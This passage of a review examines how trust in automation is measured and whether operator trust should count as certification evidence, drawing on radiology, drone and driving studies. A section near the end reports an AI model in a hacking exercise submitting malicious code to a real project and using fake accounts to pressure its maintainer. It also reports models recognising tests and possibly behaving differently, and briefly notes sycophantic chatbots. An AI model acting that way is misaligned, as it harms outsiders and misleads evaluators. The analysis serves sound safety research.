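Few of the 96 papers used physiological measures. Those that did recorded brain activity, muscle activity, heartbeats or eye movements. These signals can reveal reactions that an operator never mentions and show precisely when they happen. A pilot's heart may beat faster during an automatic landing because she distrusts the autopilot or because landings are dangerous. Testers can partly separate these causes by comparing the same landing with and without the autopilot. Eye tracking is easier to interpret, since a supervisor who never looks at a warning display is unlikely to catch what it shows. Razin and Alexander describe physiological measurement of trust as an active area of research and recommend combining it with questionnaires and behaviour. For now, physiological signals are weak evidence by themselves, but an authority might use them to find moments to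 ask the operator about.

### How well attitudes predict behaviour

Trust scores predict people's stated intentions well. In the studies that used descriptions of AI applications, statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70 percent of the variation in people's stated willingness to use them. But participants reported their trust and their intentions in the same survey and never had to act on those intentions.

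Porter and Fealing gave participants real choices with small bonuses at stake. Before each group of four items, participants saw the penalty for an error and chose between using Helper and sorting by hand. Their TOAST scores at the end had a correlation of −0.03 with the measure of reliance, which was the rate at which a person's choices changed as the penalty rose. This measure captured sensitivity to stakes more than total use of Helper, and it was probably noisy because each person made at most 15 such choices. The result is therefore weaker evidence against TOAST than it looks. Still, the experiment does not support Porter and Fealing's recommendation that TOAST be widely used to predict whether people will accept new systems.

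*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a wider review, also found that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance. An authority that needs to know whether operators will intervene should therefore observe interventions. Trust scores may help explain these observations but cannot replace them.

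### From the test to the field

Even good behavioural data may not predict how operators behave in service. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies in their review, only laboratory and online ones. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how well trust measures perform in operational environments.

Software that helps operators in controlled studies may not help them in ordinary practice. Computer-aided detection software, for example, marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) for a radiologist to reconsider. It helped radiologists find more cancers in controlled studies, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) later examined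 about 626,000 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read in ordinary practice from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings with or without the software. They caught 85.3 percent of cancers with it and 87.3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinics that bought the software may have differed from those that didn't, but among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it, the software was associated with missing more cancers.

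The frequency of cancer may explain part of the gap. Suppose the software marks 90 percent of cancers and also one harmless spot per examination. In a test set of 100 cases, half with cancer, 45 of its 145 marks are correct, nearly one in three. In a clinic where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, fewer than one mark in 200 is correct. Radiologists there have good reason to dismiss most marks, and may dismiss correct ones too.

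Another possible reason is that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, as Tate reported. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, compared nine radiologists' readings in the clinic and in a laboratory. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. Laboratory tests can underestimate people's performance as well as overestimate it, so an authority cannot correct test results by subtracting a fixed amount.

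Current AI has done better in practice. In 2025, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. The AI also determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, so the trial tested the whole screening process and cannot show how well individual radiologists relied on the AI.

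Radiologists may still follow bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but about 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 percent. A screening programme can still improve if wrong suggestions are rare, but the radiologists would offer little protection if an update made the software worse.

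Testers of drones face a similar difficulty, because at a realistic error rate a short trial may contain too few errors to measure whether operators catch them. If testers plant more errors, operators may become more suspicious than they would be in service. Porter and colleagues recommend a long period of ordinary use before formal testing, because complacency usually takes time to develop. Testers could then add occasional errors at unannounced times, using a simulator if a live error would be dangerous, and compare the results with operators' behaviour in service.

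### Records for an outside audit

An outsider can check a claim about operators only by recalculating it from the original records. Porter and colleagues recommend that systems have built-in equipment for recording data about themselves, which could also capture use outside formal tests. For the landing detector, a test team would need to keep:

- the software version, settings, weather and task for each landing;
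- the operator's training, experience and orders, and whether she was free to ignore the detector;
- her own judgement before she saw the advice, on at least a sample of landings, since asking every time could change how she works;
- the advice, any warnings, her final action and the time of each;
- the correct answer, and how the testers established it;
- which errors the testers planted, and what operators knew about them;
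- the exact wording and order of the questionnaire, when she completed it, and her answer to every item;
- everyone who took part, including those who dropped out, and the analysis plan as it stood before the test.

Dropouts can bias a comparison. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, 419 people started and 120 left early, 63 percent of them from the groups that had received an explanation of how Helper worked. The people who remained in those groups may have been unusually patient or interested.

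Rules for discarding answers can also affect trust scores. Wright and colleagues removed 101 of 604 questionnaires, some because they were incomplete and others because their answers seemed contradictory. One rule removed a questionnaire if at least three of the five distrust ratings matched at least four of the seven trust ratings. This would catch careless respondents, but it would also remove an operator who sincerely gave a 6 to four trust statements and three distrust statements, perhaps because she thinks the drone nearly always works but fears its failures. An auditor who had only the average scores could not tell that her answers had been excluded.

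## Displays, explanations and training that change calibration

Designers and trainers can try to correct operators' trust by stating how reliable a system is, displaying its confidence as it works, explaining its reasoning, preparing operators before they use it, or making them think before they accept its advice. Many of these interventions improve decisions on average. An authority that counts on operators to catch a machine's errors needs to know specifically whether an intervention helps them catch more.

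### Accepting more advice or recognising bad advice

Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong. At first she accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. A reassuring display would make her more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, while a diagnostic display would help her spot the wrong ones.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | Discrimination (d′) |
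|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 75 | 1.09 |
| Reassuring | 69 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 79 | 1.15 |
| Diagnostic | 60 of 75 | 6 of 25 | 79 | 1.55 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions under uncertainty. It is calculated as

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0.

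Both displays raise the number of correct decisions to 79. But she follows 15 wrong recommendations with the reassuring display, more than without any display, and 6 with the diagnostic one. The two displays are equally useful if rejecting good advice does as much harm as following bad advice, but only the diagnostic display helps if following bad advice can kill someone.

In their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues sort interventions by whether they produce warranted or unwarranted trust. Information about what a system can do should produce warranted trust, while a good reputation or a human-like appearance can produce unwarranted trust. They excluded experiments that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because whether more trust is an improvement depends on how good the system is. Only two medical papers remained, and many others in that field had tried to increase trust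 regardless of what the system could do.

Trust ratings are also a poor measure of whether an intervention has worked. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and in that study trust ratings fell more than reliance did.

### Stating how reliable a system is

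Operators who must estimate a system's reliability themselves often get it wrong. In some of the experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues review, people trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little. The simplest remedy is to give operators the system's reliability figure.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with the combat identification aid mentioned earlier. Bryant (2009) describes how such devices work in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence project that included the experiment. A unit on a soldier's rifle sends out a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

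How a soldier should treat a missing reply depends on how often it means an enemy. If 80 percent of targets that don't reply are enemies, the odds that one of them is an enemy are 4 to 1. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, she should fire only when what she sees favours an enemy by more than 10/4, or 2.5 to 1. If only 67 percent are enemies, the odds are about 2 to 1, and the threshold rises to about 5 to 1. A soldier who doesn't know the percentage cannot set this threshold correctly. The experimenters calculated the best threshold for each condition and compared it with the one each participant used, which showed whether that person relied on the aid too much or too little.

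Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, but their trust and reliance became appropriate when the experimenters told them the true figure. In a later experiment in the same project, a symbol that faded as reliability fell helped people distinguish friends from enemies. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and its identification of the target appeared together than when they appeared separately.

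Other studies show limits to this result. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. The Wischnewski survey describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and colleagues in which people given a false performance figure soon disregarded it and adapted to the performance they observed. This is reassuring for systems whose errors are frequent and visible, but operators cannot check a stated rate of very rare errors by observing performance.

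### Displaying confidence case by case

A live confidence display is meant to show an operator when the system is likely to be wrong, which an average reliability figure can't do. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested one with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, and the others also saw its confidence change during the flight. Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

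A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions in which a decision aid that was right 75 percent of the time recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which they knew meant 90 or 60 percent. These students were neither more accurate nor faster than the others.

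The numbers behind the labels may explain the different results. In the icing experiment, according to the 2024 paper, the system was right in 89 percent of cases when its confidence was high but in only 25 percent when it was low. Suppose that each level comes up half the time and that there are only two possible answers. An operator with no other information can then do one of two things:

| Right decisions if the operator | Icing experiment (89% and 25%) | Vehicle experiment (90% and 60%) |
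|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the advice | 57% | 75% |
| Rejects it when confidence is low | 82% | 65% |

Rejecting low-confidence advice raises accuracy by 25 percentage points with the icing figures, as some of the pilots said they did, but lowers it by 10 points with the vehicle figures. A low-confidence label could help in the vehicle case only if it made people check the advice more carefully. The students could have done this, since the facts behind each recommendation were on the screen. They took longer over low-confidence advice and found it more work. They rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, and they did not get better at telling the two apart.

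The benefit that McGuirl and Sarter found therefore still stands for a system that can identify cases in which it is usually wrong, but it does not extend to every system with a confidence display. According to the 2024 paper, people in several of the more favourable experiments were also doing a second task, and busy operators may depend more on confidence information. This is worth testing because many real operators are busy.

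Confidence displays can also mislead. In the experiments covered by the Wischnewski survey, uncertainty information increased workload in some cases but not others, and in one it led to overtrust because the cues were unreliable. An authority would have to check that when the system displays "90 percent confident", it is right nine times out of ten in the conditions where it will work.

Language models can express doubt in words. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's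 not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The wording of a warning can therefore matter as well as its content, and a developer could change that wording in an update without changing the model's accuracy.

### Showing plans, reasoning and projections

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model is a widely used scheme for displaying a system's reasons, which a confidence score does not provide. It has three levels. Level 1 shows the operator the system's goals and planned actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the predicted outcome if the operator follows its advice.

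In 2016, Mercado and colleagues tested these levels with people who managed several uncrewed vehicles with advice from a software agent. People used the advice more accurately and trusted the agent more when the display showed more levels. Their decision times and reported workload did not increase.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* shows more clearly what produces such gains. Each student completed 100 missions with a simple display and 100 with a detailed one. The simple display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The detailed one also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, and how it had adjusted its figures.

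With the detailed display, students accepted more of the right advice and rejected wrong advice about as often as before. This improved their discrimination between the two, though they also became more inclined to agree overall. They decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more.

This is striking because the errors were visible. When the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed the rain symbol but the aid's chart did not. When it had miscalculated, the chart showed the wrong figure. The students knew that the aid was only "reasonably reliable", had up to 25 seconds for each mission and learned after each one whether the aid had been right. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so students had to work out whether a mistake changed the answer. The display made good advice easier to confirm, but finding an error that made the advice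 wrong still took effort.

In other experiments with similar tasks, more transparency also made people more willing to agree with the advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent displays rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. But *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) again found that greater transparency made people's decisions faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Studies with experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear power plant control and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance too.

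The main finding of Mercado and colleagues has therefore held up well. It needs a qualification for certification, because a team can become more accurate even when its human member catches no more of the machine's errors. An authority should ask what share of wrong recommendations operators rejected, and should not accept overall accuracy as a substitute.

### Explaining errors and answers

In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues studied how explaining a system's mistakes affects people's trust in it. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated detector. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector unless the experimenters had explained why it might err, for example because a tree's shadow can resemble a human figure. With this explanation, people trusted the detector and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve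 their trust.

Explaining why a system made an error can make the error seem like an understandable exception. This can correct undue distrust of a good system, but it can also lead operators to excuse a bad one. The explanation helps operators judge when to rely on the system only if they can recognise the conditions in which errors occur. For example, operators who are told that "the detector confuses shadows with people" can watch for shadows, whereas "sensor data can be ambiguous" is too vague to help them anticipate errors.

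Later findings on explanations are mixed. Among the experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues review, visual explanations improved calibration in one, while explanations of individual predictions had no effect in another. In a third, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable, and in a fourth, they helped less when the task was harder. The survey also cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. Those researchers suggest the extra information may have overloaded people. If so, designers could make a system less safe by giving people more information, even if it is accurate.

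Language models make this problem harder because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and other colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources give readers something outside the model to check. Contradictions also help readers, but improving the model's prose may remove the contradictions without removing the errors.

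Plans written by AI agents can mislead people in the same way. In a 2025 study by Gaole He and two colleagues, 248 people used a language-model agent for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. The agent worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary, but people easily trusted poor plans that looked plausible. Reviewing a plan is therefore a weak safeguard unless the reviewer has some way to test it.

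Few studies have followed how people adjust after a language model fails. The review by Fike and colleagues included two studies of ChatGPT, and neither measured how users' reliance changed after errors. Experiments with language models now support Dzindolet's warning about undeserved trust. Her more hopeful finding, that an explanation can keep people from rejecting a good system after a few errors, has received less attention in this work.

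### Preparing people before they use a system

Training can give operators similar knowledge before a failure, when they have time to absorb it. German psychologists tested this in a driving simulator study published in 2019. The 47 participants played a game on a tablet while supervising a car that drove and overtook by itself on a motorway. Half learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car pull over and stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

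Halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for about half of each group. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 throughout.

| Drivers who experienced the malfunction | Trust before it | Trust just after it | Trust after driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 without preparation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| 12 with preparation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dipped and recovered in the unprepared group but hardly moved in the prepared one. Hearing about the car's weakness did not significantly reduce initial trust, which should reassure manufacturers who fear that honest instructions will put customers off. However, the groups were very small. The analysis found a significant dip in one group and no significant dip in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. The preparation also combined an explanation with practice, so the experiment cannot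 show which mattered.

Practice alone may not stop drivers from losing trust in a car that hands over control as its designers intended. In an earlier experiment by the same team, all 31 participants practised taking the wheel when the car reached the limit of what it could handle. Trust still fell briefly after the first request to take over on the main drive. It fell further after a second request near the end and had not recovered by the last measurement. In the group whose car never malfunctioned, for example, trust dropped from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02.

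Trust can stay steady without being calibrated. A driver who already knows about glare learns little from one stop caused by it, so she has no reason to change her opinion of the car. If the car began to stop for some other reason, her trust ought to fall, but the experiment did not test whether it would. The experiment also did not show that prepared drivers took over more safely.

Khastgir and colleagues, whose work Wischnewski and colleagues summarise, came closer to measuring safety because they counted accidents. Telling people what an automated vehicle could and could not do before they used it increased trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. People can trust a limited vehicle more and still use it more safely if they know when not to rely on it. Without the accident data, the rise in average trust would have looked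 like a warning sign.

### Making people think first

Even a well-informed operator may accept advice out of habit. Designers can interrupt this habit with cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues compared three versions of it in a study of 199 people who used an AI system to help them choose healthier ingredients for meals. In one version, people made a choice before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's advice, and in the third they saw it only if they asked for it.

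These designs significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so they may give the least help to the operators who most readily accept advice.

Pausing before landing also lengthens flights. In 1,000 flights, the original landing detector makes about 16 errors in the 800 flights in clear weather and 60 in the 200 in fog. A 30-second pause before every landing adds 500 minutes of flying, or at least 6.6 minutes for each error the operator catches. Pausing only in fog adds 100 minutes, or at least 1.7 minutes per error caught. A drone that is low on battery may not be able to wait 30 seconds.

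Wischnewski and colleagues call an intervention static if it treats all users alike, and adaptive if it responds to signs that a particular user is relying too much or too little on the system. By this definition, a pause in fog is static because it depends on the conditions but is the same for every operator. The pilots' confidence display was also static, because it changed with the system's confidence and not with the pilot's behaviour.

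Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, argue that researchers have focused heavily on continuous transparency and too little on detecting poor calibration when it happens. The Wischnewski survey describes an experiment of theirs in which people looked for potholes with an automated aid. A cue appeared when someone relied on the aid while its accuracy was low or ignored it while its accuracy was high. People who received these cues performed better than people who continuously saw information about the aid's performance.

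Adaptive prompts do not always work. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, people whose trust seemed inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. This instruction did not make their decisions more accurate or add to the benefit of a more transparent display. One possible reason is that telling people to be careful does not tell them what is wrong. Buçinca's designs made it harder to accept advice without thinking, whereas these participants could read the instruction and carry on as before.

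Adaptive cues are also limited by what the software can detect, however attentive the operator is. To warn someone that she is relying on a system too much, the software needs a signal that the system's accuracy is currently low. A visibility sensor can provide that signal in fog, but the software has none for a fault that nobody has anticipated, such as a detector that misses people in white coats on snow and reports high confidence each time.

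Some systems adjust their own behaviour as well. Chen and colleagues, also in the Wischnewski survey, built a robot that estimated its human partner's trust from her actions and used the estimate in deciding what to do next, which improved the team's performance. But such a robot might avoid a difficult task until its partner trusts it more, so her trust would depend partly on which tasks the robot had selected. To interpret her trust, a tester would need a record of the tasks the robot avoided.

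## The argument for counting trust evidence in certification

If displays and training can bring operators' trust closer to what a machine can do, an authority might learn something about the machine from the people who have used it. Lyons and colleagues based a 2017 proposal on this idea. Developers would explain an autonomous system to the people who design, test and use it, and those people would then train with it in increasingly difficult scenarios. Lyons and colleagues expected this to "augment and potentially reduce the burden" of existing verification, validation and certification.

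### Transparency and graded training

Lyons and colleagues use "transparency" for any communication that helps people and a machine share an awareness of the situation and an intention. They ask for five kinds of information:

- Intent is what the system is for, what it gives priority to and how it deals with people, for example whether it will accept a delay to reduce a risk.
- Task information covers its current goal, its progress and its mistakes. A car's navigation system provides this when it displays "recalculating" or reports a lost signal.
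- Environment information covers conditions such as weather, terrain or a weak radio link, and how they limit the system.
- Analysis is how the system reaches its decisions and why they might be wrong.
- Teamwork is who does what, and when control changes hands.

Designers, testers and users each check this information in their own way. The proposal includes a table of what each role should look for, from which these entries come (reworded):

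| | Designer | Tester | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sensors are accurate across a representative sample of their specified range | Changes in sensor data match changes in the surroundings | Display and training show how the system's capabilities change with conditions |
| Analysis | The logic behind its behaviour is traceable to the code | Its behaviour fits its moral programming in varied settings | The reasons for actual and possible errors are clear |
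| Teamwork | Handovers are traceable to sensor inputs | Handovers come at sensible points in varied scenarios | The system tells the user when she can safely take control |

For example, the delivery drone hands control to its pilot in heavy gusts. The designer should be able to link each handover to a wind reading. The tester flies the drone in many kinds of wind and checks that handovers come early enough, and the pilot needs a warning she can act on.

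Many of the entries for designers and testers describe ordinary engineering, and some are hard to satisfy. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are among the most promising ways to build such systems and among the least understandable, so tracing behaviour to code may explain little. Razin and Alexander add that testers rarely have access to the code and model parameters. The entries for users are mixed. A pilot who knows how wind affects the drone is better prepared to catch its errors, but another entry asks for an interface familiar to the user, which a bad drone could also have.

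Before approving a system, an authority needs experienced people to judge it, but hardly anyone has used it yet. Lyons and colleagues therefore propose training these judges through instructional scaffolding, a teaching method in which beginners get extra help that trainers withdraw as the exercises become harder. A trainer might first slow a scenario down, point out a sensor reading that the trainee has missed, or ask her to explain the machine's decision. Later scenarios would include conflicting goals, degraded communications and wrong sensor data. The machine would do well at some tasks and badly at others, and trainees could see a running record of its true reliability. In the debriefing, they could question the machine about its reasons.

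The 2017 article reports no trial of this method. It cites experiments on parts of it, such as the studies by Mercado and Dzindolet on displays and explanations, but none in which an authority made better decisions because it had evidence from trained operators. The article is also unclear about what the training validates. It describes this in different places as the system's programming, the system's trustworthiness as operators perceive it, and the operators' trust. A trial that validated one of these would not validate the others.

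### The argument in four premises

The article does not set out its argument step by step, but the reasoning seems to be:

1. Engineering tests cannot cover everything an autonomous system might do.
2. Operators who understand the system and have trained with it in varied scenarios judge it accurately.
3. Their judgements and behaviour carry information that engineering tests lack.
4. Testers can record this information so that an authority can audit it.
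5. Therefore it can supplement engineering evidence, and perhaps reduce the amount of other verification needed.

To justify the word "reduce", the argument also needs the premise that evidence from operators supports the same claim as the test it replaces, at least as well. Lyons and colleagues name no test that their method would make unnecessary, and they say they are not suggesting that current software requirements no longer apply. Graded training might replace a separate study of whether pilots can read a drone's display, but it is harder to see how it could replace a test of how often the landing detector fails.

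### Training scenarios are limited too

*Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023) describes how car testing fell behind the technology. Classic tests were enough while cars were purely mechanical. Anti-lock brakes and other complex systems created too many possible scenarios for these tests to cover, so regulators added safety audits of the development process and of the system's functions. Self-driving cars add even more scenarios, and a predefined set of tests can cover only a small part of them.

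One objection is that training covers even fewer situations than engineering tests do. Fifty crews flying 40 scenarios each would produce 2,000 cases, and a simulator could run far more without any crews. Most of the standards that Kusnirakova and Buhnova reviewed already require simulated tests in unforeseen situations, although only seven deal with changes to a system after certification. The limits of engineering tests are a reason to want more evidence, but they don't show that operators can provide it.

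Lyons and colleagues could answer that operators contribute a different kind of case. A simulation without real people relies on assumptions about what people do. Real pilots misread displays, give contradictory commands and take over at bad moments, and a machine's response to these errors may need testing most. A few such cases could be worth having even if they leave most of the machine's behaviour unexamined.

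### Rare failures and plausible explanations

Lyons and colleagues cite research in which experts estimated the trustworthiness of autonomous systems better than novices did. This expertise is least useful for rare failures. If a landing detector misses a person once in 10,000 landings and 20 operators each make 100 landings, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them sees a miss. Even after careful training, all 20 might sincerely tell the authority that the detector never misses anyone. Trainers can stage failures, but only the ones they have thought of.

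The best reply is that operators who understand how a system works can predict failures they haven't experienced. An operator who knows that the detector relies on contrast can predict that it will miss someone in a white coat on snow, even if she has only flown in summer. Engineers can then test her prediction. Transparency would thus help operators find failures that neither they nor the engineers had seen.

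This works only if operators use what they learn about the system. According to Razin and Alexander, research suggests that people seldom assess each explanation critically. Instead, they form a general impression of whether to trust the system, and the mere appearance of transparency can reassure them. In Dzindolet's experiment, which Lyons and colleagues cite in favour of transparency, the explanation also raised undeserved trust.

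Testers should therefore test whether trained operators judge a system accurately, for each system and each group of operators. They could ask an operator before each scenario to predict what the drone will do. But even if her predictions were perfect in ordinary scenarios, testers still wouldn't know how she would do with a failure that nobody had anticipated.

### Counting the same demonstration twice

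Suppose a developer demonstrates 200 successful landings to engineers and operators. The engineers report 200 successes, and the operators report high trust. An authority that treats these reports as two pieces of evidence has counted the same landings twice.

Accurate judgement makes this problem worse. If an operator's trust exactly matches the success rate she has observed, her rating adds nothing to the test log. When her rating departs from the log, the authority has to find out whether she noticed something or made a mistake. The premise that operators judge accurately is therefore in tension with the premise that they add information, at least when the evidence is an overall rating of the machine.

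Operators can add information in other ways. One might notice that the drone drifts left just before touchdown, which nobody logged because every landing succeeded. Engineers can then investigate the drift, which matters on a narrow landing pad. Another operator might misunderstand a message and take control at the wrong moment. This is information about how the person and the machine interact, which testing the drone alone could not have produced. Neither observation depends on how much the operators trust the drone.

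An authority could make operators' judgements more independent by having them fly different missions from the engineers' and choose some scenarios themselves. The operators should also record their opinions before they see the engineers' results. Even then, the operators and engineers might all be watching a machine that behaves differently in tests than it will in service.

### When a system recognises a test

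The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for when AI models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour because of it. If a model did this during scenario training, engineers and operators could agree that it behaves well and still be mistaken.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the problem. UK AISI had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it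 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The incident caused no real-world harm.

AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

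These results count against one part of the 2017 proposal. A trainee who questioned this model about its intentions in a debriefing would have formed the wrong expectation of its behavior even though she heard the right answer. The model's reasons would not have helped her either. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project's maintainer was simulated, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

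The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits) in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers could not say with confidence how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test, so an authority cannot assume that the whole drop is an improvement.

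Models seem to be recognising tests more often. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic found in its audits that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. The company, cheema complains, published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

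Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, which partly answers this objection. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. This evidence is uncertain, however. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, attempted delivery in 32 percent of runs but said in 89 percent that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. An operator's report that a system did something dangerous in training is still worth investigating, but her confidence after uneventful training is weak evidence if the system could tell that it was training.

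Testers can also check for evaluation invariance, cheema's term for a system behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. They could compare matched runs with and without signs of a test. Monitoring the system in service also helps, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models' outputs describe real use as a simulation. These checks are unnecessary for a simple landing detector that cannot distinguish a training flight from a delivery.

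### Vendors and the score that becomes a target

Testers can record everything operators do and say, but an audit of those records shows only whether the data are genuine. Genuine data could still reflect a vendor's skill at persuasion. Razin and Alexander use Tesla to illustrate vendors' interest in maximising trust. In early 2022, Tesla was the company people most trusted to develop safe autonomous vehicles, yet its cars accounted for 91 percent of crashes related to self-driving. The crash figure is hard to interpret without knowing Teslas' share of all self-driving. Whatever that share was, the trust ranking would not help a regulator, since people can trust a company without knowing its crash rate.

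Honest vendors may also have trouble getting credit for their honesty. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the market for AI with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so discount every seller's claims. A company that invests in safety then cannot charge more for it. If it documents its system's weaknesses, it also gives useful material to competitors, plaintiffs and regulators, a risk that a company disclosing little avoids. The transparency that Lyons and colleagues ask for could therefore disadvantage the most candid developers most.

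Customers do not always correct for this. Razin and Alexander observe that leaders often feel pressure to make a particular programme succeed and may put more resources into it after repeated failures. A military customer that needs a certificate to justify its spending might welcome high trust scores as much as the vendor does.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose trust scores have tracked drone quality fairly well in the past, and an authority now requires an average of 5.5 out of 7. A developer whose drone scores 5.1 could spend a year improving the landing detector, or it could choose friendlier operators, give the drone a calmer voice and hand out the questionnaire after an easy flight. If the second plan is cheaper, scores will rise without any improvement in quality and will no longer track it as they did before.

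A score can rise because quality falls. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to conversational AI that tells users what they want to hear, which improves satisfaction ratings but makes the system less reliable. The 2017 proposal is vulnerable to a milder form of this problem. It uses training both to "foster trust" and to assess whether a system deserves trust, so a trainer who is very good at fostering trust can spoil the assessment.

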